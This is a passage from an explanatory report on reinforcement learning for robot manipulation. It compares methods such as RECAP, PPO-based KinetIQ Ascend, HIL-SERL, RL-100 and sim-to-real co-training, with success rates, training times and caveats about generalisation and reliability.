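Amin and colleagues tested this choice on T-shirts and shorts by training two other methods on the same data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates good actions strongly and largely ignores bad ones, reached a reasonable success rate but produced slow policies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, needed an approximate probability and very small updates to stay stable, and it performed poorly. Both struggled to improve on the policy RECAP had before any practice.

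This is a fair test of which method gets the most out of stored data, but it is less fair to PPO in general, which works best on fresh attempts by the current policy. Amin and colleagues couldn't collect new robot data every few training steps, and they suspected that this was part of PPO's trouble.

### What practice did for coffee, laundry and boxes

In each round of RECAP, the robots attempt the task, people mark each episode as a success or failure, and the value function and policy train on everything collected for that task so far. Both models restart from their pretrained versions each round, which keeps them from drifting over several rounds. A round of training took an average of about 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

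| Task and time limit | Practice data | Change from practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 autonomous episodes | Success above 90% after round one; throughput up 50% after round two |
| Mixed laundry, scored on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 autonomous episodes, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 autonomous episodes, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
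| Cardboard boxes, 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell in round one, then doubled in round two |

The comparison model had already been trained on extra demonstrations of the same task. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. In most of the remaining box-assembly failures, the robot ran out of time. Outside the test set-up, one robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

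The task with T-shirts and shorts gives the clearest evidence that practice itself helps, because nobody corrected the robot. Each round used only 300 attempts, about 1/2,000 as many as the 2018 grasping project. On the same task, leaving the autonomous episodes out of training made the result worse.

Another experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often left it facing down. After two rounds of 600 episodes, it succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text, Amin and colleagues attribute this to RL without any interventions, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. The result shows that a few days' worth of data can remove a specific mistake, though the corrections may have contributed.

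### KinetIQ Ascend: PPO with fresh data

In June 2026, Humanoid reported good results with PPO, the method that had done badly in the RECAP comparison. Its robots collect new attempts with the latest policy while a server trains it, so PPO gets the fresh data it needs. For each action, the algorithm calculates the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

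The objective makes actions with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a small fraction ε in one update.

Calculating the ratio requires the probabilities that flow matching doesn't readily supply. Humanoid gets them by adding noise at one randomly chosen refinement step. The outcome of that step then follows a bell curve centred on the point the network would otherwise have produced, and the curve's height is easy to calculate. The noise also makes the robot try slightly different movements, which it needs to do to discover better ones. The engineers used as much noise as they could without noticeably harming performance, and added none at the last step, to limit jitter.

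The reward is again sparse. The robot earns it for completing the task, with small deductions for easily detected mistakes, such as a missed grasp. Later rewards count for less, which favours finishing quickly. If a wrist sensor measures too much force, the robot stops, retraces its last movements and ends the episode. It learned to trigger this reflex less often as training went on.

#### Raising the speed in steps

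Random noise can produce small variations on a movement, but it is unlikely to produce a way of doing everything 50% faster. Humanoid therefore speeds up the robot directly and uses RL to recover the lost performance. In one run, the starting policy earned an average reward of about 0.8 at its normal speed of 60 movement targets a second. When the engineers raised the speed to 75, the reward fell to about 0.4, then recovered as the robot learned the new timing. The reward fell and recovered again when they went to 90. When they instead ran the original policy directly at 90, it did so badly that RL could not reliably have restored its performance.

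#### When the idle arm drifts

Humanoid's model plans two seconds ahead, but the robot follows each plan for only a fifth of a second before switching to a new one. To avoid a jerk at the switch, the model receives a prefix, which is the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out before the switch. During imitation, the model learns to copy this prefix and continue smoothly from it.

The RL reward depends only on the movements that the robot carries out, which don't include the copied prefix. Over a long run, the copying became inaccurate, and the errors compounded because each plan supplies the prefix for the next. The arm that wasn't doing the task slowly drifted, then the robot began to oscillate, and finally training broke down. Humanoid fixed this by adding a training term that penalises inaccurate copying regardless of the reward. More generally, a skill that the reward doesn't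 measure can decay during RL fine-tuning, even when the robot depends on it.

#### A gain that was not a gain

In another run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but none of the gain came from RL. The engineers had also been running the original, unchanged policy in about one episode in ten, and its reward rose just as much because the task had become easier during the run.

Humanoid measures all its reported gains against such a baseline, running at the same time. This comparison should be more trustworthy than one between last week's robot and today's, because objects, hardware and surroundings change over several days.

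| Task | Robot time | Success | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour |
| Handing over a water bottle | About 3 days | 80% to 98% | Up 85% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes an hour |

The three tasks improved in different ways. With the rings, cycle time fell from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds, which accounts for nearly all of the 42% gain in throughput. The robot still missed a third of its grasps and had to retry. With the totes, shorter episodes multiplied throughput by about 1.8, and fewer failures multiplied it by about another 1.3.

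### Does practice help with anything else?

For the RECAP results, Amin and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task, had it practise where they wanted it to work, and tested it there. This is sensible for a customer who needs a robot for one job, but it gives little evidence of whether a robot that has practised making espresso is any better at loading a dishwasher.

Humanoid found that some of the gains from practice carried over to closely related work. After practising only with water bottles, the robot handed over 40% more snack cans an hour and 13% more small soft bags. The ring robot practised only the picking stage, but it did the whole job, including the transfer, at the higher speed. The bottle policy could still use whichever arm it was told to, although nobody had rewarded this during practice.

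These gains are encouraging because someone who wants a robot to pick a hundred products may not need to run RL on each. But the demonstrations had already included cans and bags, even though the practice stage had not, so the robot was getting better at something it already knew how to do. The gain was also large for cans, which resemble bottles, and small for bags, which suggests that practice helps less with objects that differ more from the ones practised. Humanoid adds that the bag baseline was already strong, which left less room to improve.

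A more direct approach is to practise many tasks with one model. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots from AGIBOT and eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking a shop, with varied products, shelves and instructions. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, took three to five minutes each. The method learns a score for each movement and calculates which small change would raise it. It then turns that change into a training target for the flow-matching steps, which is another way to avoid calculating probabilities.

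After four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours in total, the shared model averaged 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the same model trained only on demonstrations. A version of RECAP that the team adapted to train all eight tasks together scored 0.85, as did an imitation method that also learned from attempts during deployment. One network can therefore practise several jobs at once without getting worse at the others.

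The 0.95 includes partial credit on the four long tasks, so it isn't a success rate. Human judges gave each step of those tasks a full point, half a point for a retry or small flaw, or nothing, and the average was 0.91. In a six-step task, that means losing about half a point per attempt, which could come from one retry or small flaw in nearly every attempt, or from one step failing completely in about half of them. Wang and colleagues also tested only tasks that the robots had practised, so their result shows that RL can maintain breadth but not that it can increase it. π0.7 combined separate skills differently, by learning partly from the recorded episodes of RL specialists.

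### How much of the improvement comes from people?

All these robots had human help. Physical Intelligence's staff judged the episodes, reset the scene and often took over mid-attempt. The AGIBOT robots also had people ready to intervene. Humanoid could automate the reward for picking up rings, but its bottle task needed someone to take the bottle.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of the gains from human corrections and from practice. It describes training on up to 96 two-armed robots, with five tasks that included folding clothes, screwing a stool together and packing a phone with its accessories. Models trained on demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. Interventions by human operators raised this to 81.0%, and practice without further demonstrations or corrections raised it to 97.3%. The final tests used 120 attempts per task on two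 robots that had taken no part in the practice. Success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% across the tasks, and people controlling the same robots did worse on every task.

When a robot fails, this method automatically takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It then searches for successful attempts, by any robot in the fleet, that passed through similar moments. Training repeats those parts of the successful attempts more often, so the model gets more practice copying what worked in situations like the ones before failures. The method doesn't use a value function.

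Which experience the robots learn from matters a great deal. With 16 robots on the phone task, the full method succeeded in 86.7% of tests, but copying all successes equally gave 64.2%, well below the 79.2% the robots had started with. With only eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse on two tasks, possibly because a small fleet doesn't produce enough varied successes to match the failures. With 96 robots, success on the phone task reached 98.3%.

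In the same experiments, RECAP scored 11.5 percentage points lower on average. On the phone task it ended at 75.0%, below its starting point, despite having extra human corrections. The test used only one round of RECAP, in the team's own version, so it doesn't settle which method is better. But it shows that a robot can learn a lot from practice by imitating carefully selected behaviour, without an explicit estimate of each action's advantage. Whether to call that RL is partly a matter of definition, since the aim is still to maximise success based on outcomes.

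Practice doesn't always help. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot had two rounds of learning from its own attempts. Neither copying its successes nor training with RECAP-style labels, which mark actions as good or bad, produced any improvement beyond the noise in the tests. The model did respond to the labels, succeeding 30% of the time when asked for good actions and 24% when asked for bad ones, but plain imitation worked about as well as asking for good actions. Adding human coaching gave mixed results.

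One weak point is the value function, because a bad estimate puts the wrong label on an action. Standard RECAP trains the value function on a set of episodes and then uses it to label those same episodes. According to *SimPT* (2026), the function can partly memorise them, which makes the labels unreliable. A revised version that addressed this and smoothed the estimates plugged in a network cable in 24 of 25 tests, compared with 18 for the standard version. It succeeded in every case the standard version did, and if the two were equally good, all six differences would favour the same version only about one time in 32. *ROVE* (2026) applies RL to a humanoid with multi-fingered hands and treats robust value estimates as especially important for such a complex body.

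### Would more practice reach 99.9%?

Humanoid wants its robots to succeed 99.9% of the time, and says it now has "line of sight" to that target. Its main evidence is a graph of learning on the same task in simulation and on a real robot. The two curves match as far as the real robot's data goes, and the simulated curve continues to 100%. The company concludes that it can reach full reliability with more robot time and computing power, without new methods.

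The match suggests that experiments in simulation are a good guide to which training methods will work on the robot, and that real-world noise doesn't stop RL early on. But early progress is only weak evidence of how reliable a robot will eventually become. For example, two robots might both start out failing 20% of the time. Practice can eventually remove all of the first robot's failures, but the second has a 1% failure rate that practice can't reduce. If each day of practice leaves about 37% of the removable failures, the robots will fail 2.7% and 3.6% of the time after two days. In a test of 300 attempts, that is about eight failures against eleven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After five days, the first robot succeeds close to 99.9% of the time, while the second is stuck near 99%.

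The real curve may also flatten sooner, because a simulator contains only the problems someone built into it, while a real warehouse also has torn labels, worn grippers and totes with sticky handles. At the speeds Humanoid reports, four days of continuous practice amounts to roughly 12,000 to 27,000 tote lifts. A problem that arises once in 5,000 lifts would occur only two to five times in that period, which gives RL very little to learn from. Five such problems would together use up the whole allowance of one failure in a thousand lifts. The real task also changes over time, as Humanoid's false gain shows, whereas a simulated task stays the same unless someone alters it.

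Practice could still help with some rare problems indirectly. If training on bottles makes a robot better with cans, then training on common mistakes may also make it better at recovering from unusual ones. A large fleet would also meet rare problems more often. Working at the same rate, 96 robots would see a one-in-5,000 event dozens of times a day. These are good reasons to expect further improvement, but neither guarantees 99.9% success. The best results so far are 98.9% for Humanoid's totes and 99.2%, or one failure in 120 attempts, for the fleet's flower arranging. To reach its target, Humanoid would have to eliminate about ten of every eleven failures its tote robot still makes.

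## How fast can a robot learn one precise task by trial and error?

A robot can learn one precise task, such as pushing a memory card into its slot, in 15 minutes to a few hours of practice if it starts with a few dozen demonstrations. Several teams have reported that their robots then succeeded in every test. But people had to set up the cameras, find a way to detect success and, in most cases, correct the robot while it practised. Each task also needed its own trained policy. The results show that learning on real robots no longer has to be slow, but they give much less evidence about whether a general-purpose robot is near.

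### Reusing every attempt

Most of the fast methods use *off-policy actor-critic learning*. The robot saves each step of its practice in a *replay buffer*: what the sensors showed (o), the movement (a), the reward (r) and what the sensors showed next (o′). "Off-policy" means that training can use data from earlier versions of the policy or from a person, because each entry records what happened after a movement, regardless of who or what chose it. PPO, the algorithm behind KinetIQ Ascend, instead needs fresh attempts by the current policy.

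The *critic* is a network, Q(o, a), that scores a movement by the reward likely to follow. Training draws entries from the buffer at random and nudges each score towards

r + γ · Q(o′, a′)

where a′ is the movement the robot would now choose next. This is nearly the rule that the 2018 grasping robots used, except that a separate network now chooses the movements.

The *actor* is the policy. The training algorithm calculates how a slight change in the actor's movement would change the critic's score, then adjusts the actor to raise that score. A small bonus for randomness keeps the robot trying different movements.

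Suppose the robot holds a memory card a millimetre to the left of its slot. In an earlier attempt from this position, it slid the card to the right until it was above the slot, then ran out of time. In a demonstration, a person started directly above the slot and pushed the card in. Neither record shows the whole path from the bad position to success, but the critic can combine them. It learns from the demonstration to give the position above the slot a high score, so it gives sliding towards that position a high score too.

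As with KinetIQ Ascend, discounting later rewards makes the robot faster. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten movements a second, a success three seconds away is worth 0.74 times as much as an immediate one, and a success six seconds away 0.55 times as much. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic scores highly, so it can learn bad actions that the critic overrates. Many systems therefore train two or more critics and use the lowest score.

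Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *SERL* that careful engineering mattered more at this point than new algorithms. Their software makes many training updates for each step the robot takes. A controller running 1,000 times a second limits how hard the arm can press, so the robot can explore without bending the pins on a circuit board. Starting from 20 demonstrations per task, the robot learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a clip in 31. Learning to move an object between bins took 105 minutes, because the robot also learned a second policy that put the object back. The robot then succeeded in 100 of 100 tests on each task. Researchers at another university set up the software in under three hours and spent 19 minutes training a robot to insert a peg, which it also did in 100 of 100 tests.

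### How much people help

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added live corrections with HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The system stores these corrections with the 20–30 original demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from this human data. Without this rule, the demonstrations would soon be a tiny share of the data used for training.

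Before practice, the team spent about five minutes collecting roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, then trained a network to tell them apart. This network supplied a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card into a motherboard | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
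| Timing belt onto pulleys, two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Solid-state drive into a motherboard | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |

The percentages come from 100 tests per task. For these tasks, the imitation policy had as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of human correction, so extra human help doesn't explain the gap. Across all tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. The robots also learned to recover from problems, such as by lifting a jammed dashboard panel clear with both arms and trying again.

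RL still depended heavily on the human data. On three tasks, Luo and colleagues trained the same system with no demonstrations or corrections, and it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card in 48% of tests and never assembled the dashboard. This is good evidence that RL can't learn such tasks without human data in a few hours, but it doesn't rule out success with much more training.

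Corrections can also hurt training. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, especially early in training, because they make the critic overestimate how well the robot will do. Presumably the critic learns to assign high values to bad positions because a person got the robot from there to success.

### Keeping the VLA and training a small addition

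HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task, so it can't use the skills a VLA already has. RECAP uses them, but it retrains a model with billions of parameters, which is too slow to do after every attempt. Later systems keep the VLA and let a small network adjust its movements.

Xu and colleagues do this with an *RL token*, a short list of numbers that summarises the VLA's internal processing of the camera images. They train one network to compress that information into the token and another to reconstruct it, which forces the token to keep what matters. They then freeze the VLA. A small actor receives the token, the arm's position and the VLA's proposed chunk of movements, ã, and outputs a revised chunk, a. Training maximises

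Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the token together with the arm's position. The second term penalises large departures from the proposal, and β sets how strict the penalty is. To stop the actor from simply copying the proposal, training blanks it out half the time.

Each revised chunk has ten commands and lasts a fifth of a second. The hardest part of these tasks takes 5 to 20 seconds, so the critic assigns credit among 25 to 100 chunks instead of 250 to 1,000 commands. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty, performance fell further than when they removed any other component.

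According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the robot's median time to plug in an Ethernet cable fell from 228 time steps to 66, or from about 4.6 seconds to 1.3. People controlling the robot remotely had a median of 146 steps. The robot learned to press the connector against the port and wiggle it, which no demonstrator had done. On a harder task, driving a tiny screw, its success rate rose from 20% to 65%, which is still far from reliable.

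The robot practised only the hard part of each task, and the ordinary VLA did the rest. Xu and colleagues also tested the screw and zip-tie tasks from start to finish. Success rates were lower in these tests because errors from earlier steps, such as grasping and lifting, compounded.

In *EXPO-FT*, from Stanford (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), the VLA proposes eight chunks at each decision, and a small network makes a limited edit to each one. The critic scores all 16 versions, original and edited, and the robot carries out the best. The VLA also continues to learn by imitation during practice. When it was frozen in tests, the system did not reach a perfect score in the same amount of practice.

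The eight tasks included flipping a toy egg with a spatula, potting a pool ball and hanging a string of lights. Training for each task started with 10–40 demonstrations. After imitation alone, the robot succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 tests per task. After another 14 to 35 minutes of practice (19.1 on average), it succeeded in all 30 tests on every task, although 30 straight successes can't rule out an occasional failure.

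Some of the human help only saved time. On the tasks where Dong and colleagues checked, the robot still succeeded 30 times out of 30 without corrections, and even without the VLA's pretraining, but it needed more practice. The runs without pretraining presumably still used the demonstrations, so they don't contradict the HIL-SERL work, in which learning from scratch failed.

Short practice doesn't always bring a robot to a 100% success rate. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* describes a similar approach, which adds small learned corrections to a frozen imitation policy. On real robots, 15 to 76 minutes of data raised the success rate from about 14–23% to 64%.

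### RL-100: imitation, then stored data, then live practice

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, spent longer on each task and aimed for reliability. They first trained a *diffusion policy* to imitate 29 to 400 demonstrations. A diffusion policy turns random noise into a movement in several steps, much as flow matching does.

The second stage is *offline* RL, which improves the policy using only stored data. A critic estimates which recorded movements were better than expected, and training makes those more likely. A learned model then predicts how the task would go under the revised policy, and the revision replaces the old policy only if its estimated score is at least 5% better. This check matters because a critic's scores are unreliable for movements unlike any in the data. The robot then collects more attempts with the improved policy, retrains by imitation on the enlarged dataset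 and repeats the cycle.

Finally, the robot practises live with PPO to remove the remaining rare failures. Lei and colleagues keep this stage short because it demands the most work on the physical robot. Average success across eight tasks was 67.8% after imitation, 91.8% after offline RL and 100% after live practice. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from training on stored attempts, and live practice eliminated the remaining failures, which were about one attempt in twelve.

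In the final tests, two versions of the policy together succeeded 1,000 times out of 1,000. One of them generates its movements in a single step. The tasks included folding towels and cardboard boxes, unscrewing a nut and handling oranges at a juicer. Demonstrations and practice together took about 14 hours per task on average, ranging from 6.5 hours for a bowling game to 24.5 hours each for folding towels and placing oranges.

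The juicing robot then served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing or being retrained there. This is better evidence of reliability than a short laboratory test, since the place was new and the fruit varied. However, the robot used learned policies only to place each half orange and remove the squeezed one. It pressed the lever by replaying a recorded movement.

### What stayed the same

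The training times are hard to compare because the teams measure them differently. HIL-SERL's 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks include resets and pauses, while EXPO-FT's 19.1 minutes cover only the robot's interaction with the task. For the Ethernet cable, 15 minutes of robot data took two hours to collect. Xu and colleagues had first recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task.

The systems also differ in how much the scene could vary. Within each task, the camera set-up stayed the same, and the objects usually did too.

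| System | Starting positions | Sensor input | Success detector | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Small area, with parts often already in the gripper | Wrist and side cameras, cropped to the work | Network trained for each task | Script or person |
| RL tokens | Just before the hard step, varied slightly | Two wrist cameras and a base camera | Person | Back to a half-finished task |
| EXPO-FT | From a fixed line for the pool ball to the whole work surface for a cube | One wrist and one side camera | Hand-written rules, such as pixel colours | Automatic or by a person, depending on the task |
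| RL-100 | Marked areas of up to 75 by 55 cm | 3D points instead of ordinary images | Person, on all tasks but one | Still needed human effort |

These choices can decide whether a method works. Dong and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on four of their own tasks, and it averaged 5.5 successes in 30, which they blame on the wider range of starting positions. With extra practice it reached 27 out of 30 at picking up the cube, but only 13 at pool. HIL-SERL also failed on Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task. They point out that their robot took 50 commands a second instead of 10, and that they had not confined its movements to a small box, as the original system did. Rival teams ran both tests, and might have tuned HIL-SERL less carefully than its creators would. Still, the failures suggest that its perfect scores depended partly on a narrow set-up.

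Changes in appearance are another concern. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that recent work on RL with human corrections does not explicitly consider visual robustness, such as the ability to cope with new lighting. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured environments.

### Do many specialists add up to a generalist?

Human work is now a bigger obstacle than robot time to building a large library of skills. If each skill takes two hours, one robot could learn 1,000 skills in 83 days of continuous practice. But someone would have to provide 1,000 sets of demonstrations and 1,000 ways of detecting success, and keep resetting the scenes.

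A thousand such skills would also cover fewer tasks than one might expect, because each is narrow. Without retraining, Lei and colleagues' robot poured water instead of nuts in 90% of tests and folded a towel of a new shape in 80%. Pouring from a new kind of container succeeded only 60% of the time, even after extra training. A kitchen has dozens of containers, so a robot might need many rounds of practice to learn to pour from them all.

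The skills then have to work in sequence. Luo and colleagues built an IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts by chaining three policies, but they scripted the movements between them, which kept each policy's starting position consistent to within about a centimetre. A household robot would have to choose the next skill itself and start it from whatever state the last one left behind. Even if that caused no extra failures, a sequence of ten skills that each work 98% of the time would succeed in only 82% of attempts.

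A more promising approach is to merge the specialists into one model. Luo and colleagues proposed using trained specialists to generate training data for general models, but did not test the idea. π0.7 has since learned partly from such data, which suggests that one model can learn the skills of several specialists, though it doesn't show that the specialists' practice helps with tasks none of them has tried.

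Tests of that kind of transfer have given mixed results. Humanoid's robot improved most with objects similar to the ones it had practised on, and Physical Intelligence's coffee practice did not help with boxes. Lei and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work. The most encouraging evidence is still Google's 2021 project, where training on 12 tasks gave the robot a head start on two new ones involving cloth. All the tasks in that project shared one network, whereas the fast systems train separate policies, so what a robot learns about plugging in a cable stays in the cable policy unless someone trains it back into a shared model.

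## Can robots practise in simulation instead of the real world?

Robots can learn to walk and balance almost entirely in simulation, but handling objects is harder to learn this way. Skills practised in simulation have worked on real robot arms when engineers closely copied one small scene in the simulator, or when training also used real data, but the tasks have mostly been short and the objects simple.

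Simulation removes most of the human work that limits practice on real robots. A program can reset the scene instantly and check for success automatically, and simulated robots don't wear out or break plates. But the robot adapts to the simulator's physics, which never match the real world's exactly.

### The sim-to-real gap

A physics simulator takes the positions and speeds of the robot and nearby objects, applies the robot's command, and calculates where everything will be a moment later. Graphics processors can simulate thousands of robots at once. Menlo's *From walking to flipping* (2026), an account by the makers of the humanoid robot Asimov, describes training with 16,384 simulated robots on a single processor. If they moved at real-life speed, each hour of training would provide almost two years of combined practice.

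The lecture notes in Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* define the *sim-to-real gap* as the mismatch between two functions:

x′ = f_sim(x, u, e) in the simulator

x′ = f_real(x, u) in the real world

Here x is the current state, u is the robot's command, x′ is the next state, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as each object's mass. If the simulated table is more slippery than the real one, a robot that has learned in simulation to give a cup a brief push and let it slide into place will leave it short of the target on the real table.

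Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator's settings to match. They can also use *domain randomisation*, which OpenAI used to train its Rubik's Cube hand. This method gives each simulated robot different settings so that the policy can't rely on a single value for friction. Training can vary the lighting, colours and camera position in the same way, but randomisation varies only what the simulator already contains.

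### Why walking transfers well

Walking is easier to learn in simulation than handling objects, partly because a robot can often walk on flat ground using only its joint sensors and a motion sensor, so differences between simulated and real images don't matter. Karol Hausman also told Sequoia Capital that most of the difficulty in simulating walking is modelling the robot's own body, which engineers need to do only once. For handling, he said, the difficulty is modelling how the world reacts, so engineers would have to model every object the robot might touch.

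Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the humanoid robot company Figure taught a robot to walk using RL in simulation. Figure said it gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that the real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Lee adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

Figure has since extended simulation training to keeping a robot balanced while it works. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller called System 0, which Figure trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomised settings. Figure trained the controller to follow over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement while keeping the robot balanced, instead of writing separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. The network has 10 million parameters, sends commands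 to the joints 1,000 times a second, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

System 0 receives joint positions and body motion, but no images. A separate network, System 1, receives camera and touch-sensor data and sends System 0 target joint positions 200 times a second. In a four-minute demonstration, a robot running both networks, plus a slower one that interprets instructions, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher. Figure describes simulated RL only for System 0, so the demonstration is good evidence that balance learned in simulation holds up while a robot carries dishes, but not that a robot can learn where the dishes go, or how to grip them, by the same method.

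### Table tennis at professional level

The best recent result in sport comes from Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot. According to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, Ace won three of five matches in April 2025 against players who had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week. It could not yet outplay professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace then beat seven ranked professionals under official rules between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26.

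Careful modelling helped make it possible to use an RL policy on Ace, a table tennis robot. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) measured how each of the robot's eight joints responds to commands, including the delay, and built these measurements into the simulator. The real arm can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds and move the racket at 22 metres per second.

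However, Ace did not learn end to end from vision. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) mentions nine cameras around the court and a system that measures the ball's spin by following its logo. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) lists this sensing separately from the RL controller. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives the robot's total delay as 20.2 milliseconds, against about 230 for elite players. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 centimetres during Ace's delay and 2.3 metres, most of the length of the table, during an elite player's.

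Table tennis is difficult because it is fast, but every match uses the same kind of ball, table and net, so engineers can model these once, as with walking. A kitchen, by contrast, contains hundreds of objects, and a household robot can't count on having nine cameras around the room.

### A teacher with perfect information

Handling usually does require cameras, and images make simulated RL expensive. The computer has to draw a picture for every simulated robot at every step, and storing the pictures takes up memory, so fewer robots can train at once. Menlo avoids this with the *teacher-student method*, which it used to teach a two-armed robot to flip cartons on a moving conveyor:

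1. The teacher, a policy without cameras, learns by RL. It receives the carton's exact position and motion from the simulator.
2. The teacher performs the task while the program records its actions and the views from simulated cameras.
3. The student, a second policy, learns to imitate those actions from the camera views and the robot's joint readings.
4. The student tries the task itself. The teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on these as well.

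Only the first step uses RL. The last step deals with compounding errors, much as human interventions do on a real robot. The real robot would run only the student, which doesn't need the exact positions. Levine and colleagues' 2015 system also used exact positions only during training.

Even with perfect information, the teacher had trouble learning the flip. Menlo first rewarded it for approaching the carton, and it stood beside the carton collecting that reward. After a correction, it shoved the carton over without grasping it. After another, it dragged the carton slowly along the belt. After a week and 18 reward terms, it still couldn't flip the carton cleanly. It succeeded when Menlo added a small bonus for moving similarly to one human demonstration and used a new set of rewards that switched off once each stage was complete. Unlimited practice in simulation therefore didn't remove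 the need for human guidance. By August 2026 the student could flip cartons from camera images, but only in simulation.

### Squint: learning from tiny images

In *Squint*, Almuzairee and Christensen (2026) trained a small arm by RL directly on images from its wrist camera, without a teacher or demonstrations. They had 1,024 simulated robots practising at once. The simulator drew each image at 128 by 128 pixels and averaged it down to 16 by 16. A million colour images take up less than a gigabyte at that size, compared with about 49 gigabytes at the original size, so the replay buffer fits in the memory of one graphics card.

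The arm learned to reach, lift, place and stack, each with a cube and a can. Each of the eight tasks took 15 minutes of training on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming graphics card. The policies then ran on the real arm with no further training and succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts. Six of the seven failures were in stacking, which needs the most precision. PPO, the usual choice for simulated training, succeeded in 50 of 80 after the same training time.

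A student trained by a teacher that was always given the can's position also did worse, succeeding 53 times. Almuzairee and Christensen attribute this partly to the wrist camera. The teacher never needs to move the camera to find the can, so a student that copies the teacher gets no examples of searching.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations of RL from scratch, from images to movement, on a real arm. But the simulated scene was a close copy of the real one, the objects started within a 20-centimetre square, and each task had its own policy, chosen as the best of five training runs. The robot did worse when the real lighting changed slightly. Without random colour changes in training, real successes fell from 73 to 58. The fifteen-minute training time is very short, but it excludes the work of building the simulated copy.

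### RL-Co: keeping real demonstrations in the mix

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested RL-Co, a method that allows for the simulation being a poor copy of the real world. Their simulated tasks matched the real ones in outline but had different objects, materials and lighting.

They first trained a VLA to imitate 20–50 real demonstrations of a task together with 1,000 simulated ones, which a program had generated from the real recordings. The model then practised in simulation by RL while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations. Training minimised

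L_RL + β · L_imitation

where L_RL falls as the simulated reward rises, L_imitation measures how far the policy departs from the real demonstrations, and β sets the balance between them. The second term stops the model from forgetting what real images look like and how the real robot moves.

These are the real-world success rates for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence:

| Task | Real demonstrations only | With simulated demonstrations | With RL in simulation as well |
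|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 71.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Push the cube named in the instruction | 0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Open a drawer | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Close a drawer | 35.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Average | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

RL raised the average by 20 percentage points for this model and by 24 for the open-source OpenVLA. With only 20 to 64 attempts per task, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gain on opening drawers is too large for that. Imitation needed far more real demonstrations to approach RL-Co's results on the drawer, so simulated practice can partly replace human demonstrations.

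Simulation couldn't entirely replace real-world training data. When Shi and colleagues trained π0.5 for pick and place using only simulation, it succeeded in 6.3% of real attempts. Heavy randomisation of the table and background textures raised this only to 10.9%. RL in simulation also depended on first training the model on simulated demonstrations. Without them, it had learned almost nothing after three million steps.

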